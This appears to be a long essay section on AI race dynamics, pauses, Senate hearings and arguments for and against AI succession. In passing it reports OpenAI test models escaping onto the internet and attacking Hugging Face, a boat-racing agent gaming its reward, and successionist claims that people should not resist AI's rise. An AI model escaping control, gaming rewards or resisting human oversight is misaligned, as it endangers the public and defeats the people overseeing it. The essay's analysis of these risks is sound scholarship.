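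Rivals could also lower the expected value of racing alone. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that major powers would act if an adversary were developing a technology that might dominate them. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. If a lone racer risks war before it finishes, the expected value of racing alone is well below the value of winning.

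The technology's danger also changes the game. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, models two sides that each have 10 units of wealth. Building the technology costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. Building also has a 50 percent chance of destroying both sides' wealth. A side that builds alone therefore expects to lose 1 unit, while if neither builds, neither loses anything. If the rival is building, a side expects to lose 6 units by building and 10 by abstaining. So each side's best choice is to do what the other does, as in the assurance game.

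Changing only the chance of destruction in Grace's model gives three situations.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other side does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other side does |
| Above 90% | Do not build, whatever the other side does |

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of research. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower boundary would fall from 45 percent to about 8 percent. By her account, the median researcher in a survey put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent, a range that includes the new boundary. Two researchers who agree about China and the value of winning could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 4 percent and the other at 12.

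A country's leaders also need to know whether the other side is racing at all. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, gives reasons to doubt that China is. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government had not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a state racing to AGI probably would. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory starts a new era, and that he saw little of this in China.

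These signs are a reason to put p higher than American politicians usually do, but they do not prove that China would restrain itself. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and a government may keep its most ambitious plans out of published documents.

### Talking about a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. They thought competition could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and companies' rivalry for scarce researchers, but looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. This is sensible advice in an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same,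 because a description that lowers trust can start a race nobody wanted. It would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Evidence that race talk has made slowing down harder is mostly anecdotal. Transformer reports a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published an AI plan that opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This illustrates how one side's talk could make the other side less willing to hold back, but it is a single remark, and nobody can say whether those people would otherwise have succeeded. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a 2026 collection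 of essays from Cambridge also warned that the race framing can be self-fulfilling and narrow political choices. The two sources are not fully independent, since one of these critics, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article.

There is better evidence that companies find race talk useful. Transformer cites a report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models without regard to how people used them. The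 following year he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, so race talk may have helped to weaken California's rules but did not prevent them.

Officials can describe AI as a race without believing that AGI is near. Under President Biden, officials who thought AGI was near used the race to justify limits on selling advanced chips to China. Several of President Trump's advisers thought AGI was not near but still described a race, and they defined winning as having the world use American technology. Persuading officials that superintelligence is not inevitable might therefore not stop them from racing.

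### Ruled out before anyone tried

Grace wrote her essay because, in her experience, people who feared AI had hardly considered slowing it down. They had spent 15 years trying to design a safe superintelligence, an enormously ambitious project. When that proved hard, they dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious because it would require coordinating many people. She thought they should hold both plans to the same standard.

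She gathered the objections she had heard and answered many of them.

- **The careless will win.** If cautious countries and companies slow down, reckless ones will build AI first. Grace replied that the best course depends on the size of the risk and on other uncertain quantities, so that even against a rival who races, racing is not obviously the better choice.
- **Nobody can coordinate the whole world.** Grace replied that people often act alike without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it is a bad idea. If advanced AI would probably kill its makers too, spreading good information might do much of the work.
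- **It would antagonise AI researchers.** Some people in AI safety feared that asking for delay would betray friends who build AI and whose goodwill they need. Grace answered that many of those researchers share the fear, and that nobody has a right to endanger the world which others must respect.
- **It would gain only a year or two.** Grace thought that might be plenty. A year is eight billion person-years, in which public opinion, international relations and safety research can all change.
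- **Speed may be safer.** If progress is gradual, people meet each problem while it is still small, and safety research may work best on systems close to the dangerous ones. Grace found this plausible but undecided.

Her most useful observation is that people tend to treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, and a strong economic incentive as irresistible. Readers of Bostrom's technological completion conjecture can make the same mistake if they forget that it gives no dates. Both errors turn a question of degree into a yes-or-no question, as does calling a technology inevitable.

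The reply about sand is the weakest of her answers. Eating sand harms only the eater, and everyone can see the harm. With AI, someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent can endanger a neighbour who thinks it is 50 percent. Good information would help only if it brought their estimates together, but experts who have read the same arguments for years still disagree widely.

Grace based her claim that people had ruled out slowing AI on her own conversations, and she said that other parts of the field might be different. If there was a taboo, it did not last long. Three months after she wrote, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many prominent researchers signed it, but no leading company paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company that July. By 2023 the idea was respectable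 and companies still did not act on it, which suggests that its earlier neglect had not been the main obstacle.

### Better us than others

Several leading AI companies were founded partly because of the race argument. OpenAI said in 2018 that it had to be at the forefront of AI to influence how AI affected society. It also worried about a late race with no time for precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. According to Transformer, some OpenAI researchers became alarmed at the company's pace and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic describes its own position as a bet, reasoning that powerful AI is coming regardless, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

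The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway supports a careful developer joining the race only with the further premise that its entry does not make the others hurry. Suppose, for example, that without the newcomer, whoever builds superintelligence first has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The newcomer has a 25 percent chance of being first, and would run only a 10 percent risk. If the others do not change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 17.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes them careless and raises their risk to 25 percent, the overall risk rises to about 21 percent. The newcomer increases the overall risk if the others' risk rises above roughly 23 percent.

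Nobody knows the real figures. A newcomer that becomes a leading company can try out safety methods on the most capable systems and set standards that others copy. But each new company is another rival that needs investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become two of the fiercest competitors in the industry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also applied the argument to countries. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would advance quickly and deny their rivals the best chips.

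Grace doubted the value of having careful people in the room when superhuman AI systems are switched on. She reasoned that if the systems will pursue goals of their own, the sentiments of whoever switches them on make little difference. Even so, she admitted she would pay a lot to be there.

In one of her models, a player faces a rival who spends everything on speed, and half of the player's safety work also benefits that rival. The player should put everything into safety, even though that cuts the chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result depends on the settings she chose, but it shows that "they will build it anyway" can be true and still be a poor reason to race.

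### Six hearings in the Senate

American senators heard claims from the industry that AI is inevitable, and made such claims themselves. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from about fifteen hours of testimony into themes. She reports three shared beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies build it in the nation's interest.

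William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, saying there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Dally's point is sound for AI that is already published, but it has little bearing on systems that nobody has built, which need huge quantities of the chips his company sells.

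Leach argues that the senators picked up the industry's beliefs, but the genie metaphor does not show this. Booker used it at the opening hearing in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until September. Both were probably repeating a common expression.

Leach's most striking example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. He said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush without law enforcers. Leach takes this as proof that belief in inevitability led him to give up on slowing AI. But the comparison describes competition without rules, and a senator can help make rules. Less than two months later, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a body that would license developers of the most advanced AI. Altman had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency in May. Congress did not pass the proposal, but Leach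 is wrong to say that the two men were unwilling to consider limits on AI companies. Blumenthal was also right about a pause, since no leading company paused that year.

Leach's counts of witnesses do not match. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly representatives of the technology industry, and in her findings she counts ten such representatives among sixteen participants. But her method section and witness list both have twenty-one people. Eight people on the list belong to the technology industry alone (38 percent). Adding three whom she places partly in the industry makes eleven (52 percent), and adding two who had left it makes thirteen (62 percent). Those five include people who came to warn about the industry, such as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter asking for a pause. So the industry was the largest group of witnesses, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

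She also did all the coding herself and reports no check on whether another reader would have sorted the passages the same way. She quotes representative examples without counting how often each theme came up, so it is unclear whether inevitability was mentioned constantly or only occasionally. The study also cannot show that the testimony changed a senator's mind, because that would require knowing what the senators thought beforehand. It is good evidence that inevitability claims were present when Congress began to think about AI, but weak evidence about what effect they had.

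Leach points out a contradiction in the industry's claims. Its representatives described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. If rules can stall AI, it can be slowed, and the real disagreement is about whether it should be.

### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down alone twice in 2026, which no leading company would do if the race argument governed what companies do. In July it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI stopped some of its training to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might be critically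 dangerous in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports a two-week pause.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the second, broader pause halted all training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Altman rejected the race argument when he explained the August pause. He wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Sixteen months earlier, the company had taken a different position. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's revised safety rules, which allowed the company to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause made the race argument company policy, because it let one developer's lack of safeguards justify another's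 looser requirements.

Rivals did not visibly follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI thus restrained itself alone, but it lost far less than the lone restrainer in the game, whose payoff is zero. OpenAI says that pausing hurt it competitively, but its models were still among the strongest on the market that autumn.

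The pauses show that a company can stop quickly, but not that it would give up a year's lead. Together they lasted less than four weeks, and the company made them because it could not yet contain its own systems, a reason that would also apply to a firm determined to win. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Aguirre said that humans who want to stay in charge will need more than "a unilateral temporary pause".

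Company leaders had also begun to ask for more oversight. Gizmodo reported in June that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international body to watch over AI. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that in September Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, though he added that pacing AI did not mean stopping it. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety improved.

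Altman and Brockman's reasoning follows the assurance game. A laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, but if all of them follow the same rules, each knows what its rivals must do. In the same statement, they praise commercial competition and say that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They do not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it, so nobody can yet tell whether that limit would slow anyone down.

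Governments moved in the same direction, with even less detail. In spring 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that by September the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Talk of a race did not stop the two governments from meeting, but the meetings have so far not produced a limit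 on AI development.

### Why public wishes have not become policy

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. If inevitability claims were meant to make people accept rapid progress, they have not worked very well. But the poll does not separate fatalists from people who expect the government to act.

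*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it or banning advanced systems, and so were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The survey cannot show that trust causes support, and the analysis did not include belief in inevitability. But it suggests that some people who fear AI do not support regulation because they distrust the government. Similarly, respondents to a British survey quoted by Grace felt they had no control over AI's development, and their explanations included the power of companies and governments as well as technological determinism.

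The clearest gap is between what the public says it wants and what governments require. OpenAI has written that leading laboratories largely set their own rules. Inevitability claims may help this gap persist by giving legislators a respectable reason not to act. At least three other factors would sustain it even if nobody had ever called AI inevitable.

Profit is the most obvious obstacle to slowing AI apart from inevitability claims. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent, so a law that slowed AI could shrink millions of pensions. Transformer reports that a fund started by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million for political candidates who favour AI. Such donors would oppose limits whether or not they thought AI was inevitable, and they lose nothing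 by claiming that it is.

The race argument combines rivalry with inevitability, which makes the two harder to separate. A senator may believe that an agreement could stop superintelligence and still vote against a national limit because China has not agreed to one. In the assurance game, that vote is rational while p, the probability that China also limits development, is below two-thirds. Persuading the senator that technology is not inevitable would not change the vote, but evidence about China might.

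Getting that evidence is the problem of verification. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors thought traditional arms control unsuited to AGI. Inspectors can count missiles, but a dangerous model is a file, and the same chips train both harmless and harmful models. Aguirre is more hopeful because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He thinks governments could track the chips, require reports on how much computing each model uses, and build limits into the hardware. This would work better against large new projects than against better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. OpenAI's proposal tries to address this by also measuring how well a model predicts text. If any of these methods worked, each side could raise its estimate of p by checking, without having to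 trust the other.

The events of 2026 offer a rough test of these explanations. For years company leaders said that AI could not be slowed. From about June, several of the most prominent said that it could be and perhaps should be. If inevitability talk had been the main obstacle, removing some of it should have turned much of the public demand for a slowdown into action. In the six months since, there have been two short pauses, one proposal without numbers, and talks that have produced no written limit. This is closer to what would be expected if profit, rivalry and weak verification were the main obstacles. The test is crude because laws often take years and many officials and investors still speak of a race that America must win.

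Inevitability claims probably matter most when the other obstacles to slowing down are already low, as in the assurance game, where a small loss of confidence in the other's restraint can lead both players to race. That situation may not have arisen yet. It would arise if the United States and China had drafted a limit on AI development that inspectors could verify, and legislators still rejected it because they believed someone would eventually build the technology anyway.

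## Why the same story leads some to fear AI and others to dismiss the risk

People who agree that machines will soon out-think humanity can still disagree about whether to build them. Some want engineers to hurry because they see machine minds as the next step in evolution, while others want engineers to stop because they see no reason to expect those minds to treat people well. A third group notices that the story resembles the Last Judgement and concludes that there is nothing in it to fear.

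*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In seven pessimistic chains, from six speakers, machines match people in most kinds of thinking, people lose their special role, and machines become dominant on Earth, perhaps as "the next developmental stage". Someone who welcomes that outcome could accept every step of this reasoning.

### Machines as heirs

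Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, is now the best-known advocate of the future Moravec foresaw, in which machines succeed humans. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that this succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
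2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument, but two are open to doubt. Limiting AI doesn't require a consensus on how to run the world, since governments that agreed on little else signed a treaty against biological weapons. Intelligence also doesn't reliably bring power among people. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not become rulers. The claim is more convincing between species, because people decide the fate of chimpanzees. Which comparison suits AI depends on whether the machines have goals of their own and how much access people give them to money, weapons and factories.

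Sutton also tells a stage narrative, with "four great stages of the universe" in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things create designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could understand their own workings and improve them. He thinks people should be proud to bring about this transition. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it.

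AI safety work looks like obstruction if displacing humanity is progress. In his abstract, Sutton warns against central control "based on fear/safety". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that people should not resist their rise. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he attributes public fear of AI partly to its politicisation and recommends decentralised cooperation instead of a common purpose.

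*The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a symposium that Dan Faggella, a market researcher who wants AI companies to build a "worthy successor" to humanity, held in New York in September 2025. Many attendees thought it wrong to align AI with human values, since machines might become morally superior to us. Samuel traces the view to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. The founder of effective accelerationism has since said much the same.

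Observers disagree about how common the view is. The Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls it a niche position with influential believers. Samuel says it is not fringe, and notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But attendance is poor evidence of belief, because one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Public remarks can also be hard to interpret. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main software. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, but he didn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

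Other people accept machine rule without wanting it. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his "preferred outcome". He accepted it because he feared extinction more and thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. His preference is reasonable if extinction and machine rule are the only possibilities, but if people can still prevent superintelligence, he has left out the option he would probably like best.

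The blogger Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's informal estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing control over to AI. Williams also reports that Amodei, Anthropic's head, rejected the idea in late November, but doubts he was sincere.

### Does later mean better?

A stage's place in time doesn't by itself determine its value. Stage four cancer, for example, is worse than stage three. Sutton's "in which case" therefore needs a supporting argument.

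One argument is that each past stage seems to have added something, since planets made life possible and life produced minds. But the people judging that record are its latest product. Danaylov (2026), in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, recalls the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that evolution is a branching bush with no top. Bacteria are not failed humans, and they still thrive. Danaylov, a podcaster who once believed in the singularity, thinks people see a ladder only because they trace the bush backwards from their own branch. He answers the standard reply, that many branches converge on intelligence, by saying that convergence does not make it inevitable. Even if it did, that would show only that intelligence is common, not that it is good.

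In the interview, Sutton suggested that people could choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Sutton then said that humanity's record was poor, which made him more open to change. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the early 1900s could reasonably have wanted to be rid of the tsar and still have asked what would come next before supporting a revolution.

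Near the end, Sutton said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". This fits badly with the rest of his argument, because a succession that happens whatever people choose is not voluntary, and if people have to agree to it, they can also refuse.

A better case for succession rests on the value of the AI minds themselves. In the comments on *Alignment and succession*, one commenter imagines a future AI model so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that people come to value it for those qualities. Similarly, according to Samuel, Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be the best carrier for it.

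This argument depends on machines being conscious, which nobody knows how to establish, and on their having good values. It also requires a reason why people should disappear, since valuable machine lives could be added to human ones. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, calls this the coexistence view and finds it implausible, because minds that rule the world would have no reason to keep a species that uses resources and contributes nothing. If Torres is right, that is a reason not to create such minds, but it doesn't show that replacing people would be good.

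The requirement of good values also undermines the complaint that safety work is an obstacle. According to a June 2025 report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella's test is whether "you would gladly prefer" the new intelligence to determine the future of life. Applying that test requires finding out what goals the machine has and whether it is deceiving its makers. Safety researchers study these questions, so an advocate of a worthy successor should want more of their work.

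### The institute that wanted the singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, at age twenty, to build a superintelligence. He later recalled reasoning that either some things are truly worth doing or nothing is. If nothing was, building a superintelligence could do no harm, because nothing would matter. If some things were, a mind far better than ours would be the most likely to discover them and act accordingly. He concluded that people should build one and let it decide.

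The mistake is to assume that a superintelligence that knows what is right will act accordingly. A con artist may understand what a lonely man values better than the man's own children do, and use that knowledge to empty his bank account. Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence could know exactly what people consider right and have no motive to do it. It would pursue whatever goals its training or design had given it, and greater intelligence would make it more effective at pursuing them.

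O'Sullivan lists two ideas that Yudkowsky's circle built into a theory. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and moral values are independent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any final goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources and power, just as people with different ambitions all find money useful. Together they imply that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it had no hostility toward people.

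Yudkowsky didn't immediately conclude that nobody should build one. In 2001 he published a long proposal for "Friendly AI", and the institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, spent most of the next two decades trying to work out how to make such a system safe. By 2023 Yudkowsky thought researchers were nowhere near a solution, and he called in Time magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. The institute now campaigns for an international halt.

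Yudkowsky never stopped expecting I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but he stopped assuming that the resulting mind would be good. That was enough to change his view of it from the best event in history to the worst. He also learned that someone can keep a forecast while completely reversing their judgement of its value, which is why people with the same reading and the same friends can either welcome the forecast or fear it.

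Alarm about AI doesn't always lead to a demand for a halt. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls himself an optimist about how far and how fast AI will go, and also "deeply afraid". He recalls an AI system that OpenAI trained on a racing game in 2016. Its designers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, and it could score more by driving in circles through the same barrel than by finishing. It did that endlessly, crashing and setting its boat on fire each time round. Clark thinks today's language models have the same problem on a larger scale. He still helps to run a company that builds them, and asks the public to make such companies disclose more about what they find.

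Bloomberg Law's review *The World According to AI's Loudest Doomers* (2025) describes the "prophets of Silicon Valley" as having moved from Kurzweil's rosy future toward doom. Other critics state directly the accusation that the word "prophets" implies.

### Disguised religion

In 2008 the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that Moravec's and Kurzweil's books share the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and believers receive new, purified bodies. Geraci was mainly writing about people who looked forward to the singularity. Danaylov, who calls the singularity a religion "in everything but name", is also criticising optimists.

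In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI, identifying six elements in stories about the end of the world and matching each to the debate about AI.

| Element | In the debate about AI, according to Thelot |
|---|---|
| A spoiled world | Frail bodies and limited minds |
| A prophecy | AI will free people from both |
| A time of trials | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
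| A threat to everyone's survival | A superintelligence that doesn't share human values |
| A rescuer | The researcher who solves the alignment problem |
| A perfect age | Abundance and endless digital life |

From these similarities Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties.

The table combines beliefs held by different people. The prophecy and the perfect age come mostly from optimists, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects no paradise after the disaster and doesn't think the disaster has to happen. The pattern is also very loose. Thelot's example of a rescue in a secular story is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into one and changed its orbit. The pattern fits real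 dangers as well as imaginary ones, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but they are poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction.

### Salvation history without God

Philosophers had a similar dispute about progress long before anyone applied it to AI. Moynihan recounts how the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress is a secular version of eschatology, the doctrine of last things such as the end of the world and the Last Judgement. Christians had seen history as a single line from the Creation through the Crucifixion to a final redemption. On Löwith's account, modern thinkers kept the line and its happy ending but left out God.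 The charge was serious because modern thinkers claimed to rely on reason instead of inherited faith.

Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress had other origins. As centuries passed without the promised end, people began to think that worldly history had a course of its own. They could see their discoveries and inventions accumulate, and they started to feel that they were making that history themselves. Progress in this modest sense needs no theology. An astronomer can predict eclipses better than her predecessors because she has inherited their observations.

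But Christianity had also taught Europeans to ask where the whole of history is going, and they kept asking after its answer no longer convinced them. They turned to the new idea of progress for an answer, a move that Blumenberg called reoccupation. The idea had explained why astronomy improves, and they now used it to explain the purpose of everything. Blumenberg thought the idea itself was legitimate, and blamed the overreach on the expectations that Christianity had raised and left unmet.

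His distinction separates the parts of Kurzweil's story. The falling cost of computing is progress in the modest sense, and anyone can check it. The final epoch, in which the universe wakes up, answers the old question about history's purpose. Danaylov draws the line in the same place, writing that "the theology begins where the graph ends". Teilhard was open about the religious part of his own answer to that question.

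Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes a moral order because God judges everybody and justice prevails, whereas extinction ends that order because the beings who cared about justice are gone and the universe continues without them. He argues that extinction in this sense is a modern idea, because people could conceive of it only after they stopped assuming that the universe shares their values.

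The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is an extinction by this standard. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the passage in which the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". Nobody is judged, and being good doesn't save anyone, whereas in Thelot's religious stories the time of trials spares the worthy.

Moynihan sees some religious influence on the worried side. He compares the idea of a superintelligence that may or may not share human values to a medieval debate. Theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God could do by sheer power from what God had chosen to do, and some found the first frightening. Moynihan also finds a trace of the Christian millennium in the hope that a well-aligned AI will permanently settle every moral question. He advises people to aim for a world that is "survivable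 rather than solved". He applies the same suspicion to himself, and thinks he overreached in the closing part of his 2020 book on extinction.

### What an idea's origin can show

The argument from religion to dismissal has four parts.

1. Warnings about AI resemble religious prophecies of the end.
2. People believed those prophecies for reasons that had little to do with evidence.
3. So people believe the warnings about AI for the same reasons.
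4. So the warnings are false, or governments can ignore them.

The resemblance is real, but how close it is depends on whose warnings one reads. The claim about why people believed the prophecies is a fair generalisation, but the inference that people worried about AI have the same reasons is much weaker. Some of them may well be drawn to AI risk because it gives their lives cosmic importance. Others cite the game-playing AI whose boat kept catching fire as it collected points, or the OpenAI models that escaped onto the internet in July 2026, and neither case depends on a tradition of prophecy.

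The last step fails even if the others succeed. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because of its obvious resemblance to Genesis. Astronomers accepted the theory, now called the Big Bang, largely after they detected, in the 1960s, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which was there regardless of Lemaître's religion.

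An idea's origin can still affect how much weight its popularity deserves. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent belief that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and then finds that many clever people are issuing warnings. She thinks such warnings would appear with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 20 percent if it weren't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives

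(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33 percent.

Now she reads Moynihan and decides that people in a Christian culture are prone to prophesy doom, so the warnings would appear with 60 percent probability even without any danger. The result becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14 percent.

Now that she knows the history of the idea, other people's alarm gives her much less evidence of danger. But the history can't bring her estimate below her original 10 percent unless she thinks a real danger would make warnings less likely. It also doesn't change what she has learned from tests of AI systems.

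A 14 percent chance of catastrophe, or even a 1 percent chance, would not be a reason to ignore the matter either. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), by a former academic director of Cambridge's existential risk centre, responds to critics who said that talk of AI catastrophe sounded "closer to a religion than research". It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An airline would ground a plane over a 1 percent chance of a crash. So critics need to argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, and the story's resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't show that.

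Each side can explain the other's beliefs by pointing to motives. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build AI and also fear it suffer an inner conflict, which draws them to any story in which they are heroes and the future is good, including belief in succession. Clark says that many people "desperately want to believe" AI is just a tool, and that some are spending enormous sums to persuade others. Danaylov admits that he once profited from quoting Kurzweil and now profits from doubting him. These explanations may all be correct, but they don't settle whether machines will be dangerous.

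### Labels, goals and profits

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They link these movements through shared members and ideas, and trace the wish to create superior minds back to twentieth-century eugenics. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label is informative.

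The label does reflect something about long-term hopes. Torres points out that Amodei has written about digital human minds, and that many opponents of succession by machines still want humans to turn themselves into something else. Their quarrel with Sutton is partly about which kind of successor is best. But the label groups Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, with people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out, so that part of the charge is an inference from his other views. A person's hopes for a thousand years from now also don't determine whether next year's AI will obey its makers.

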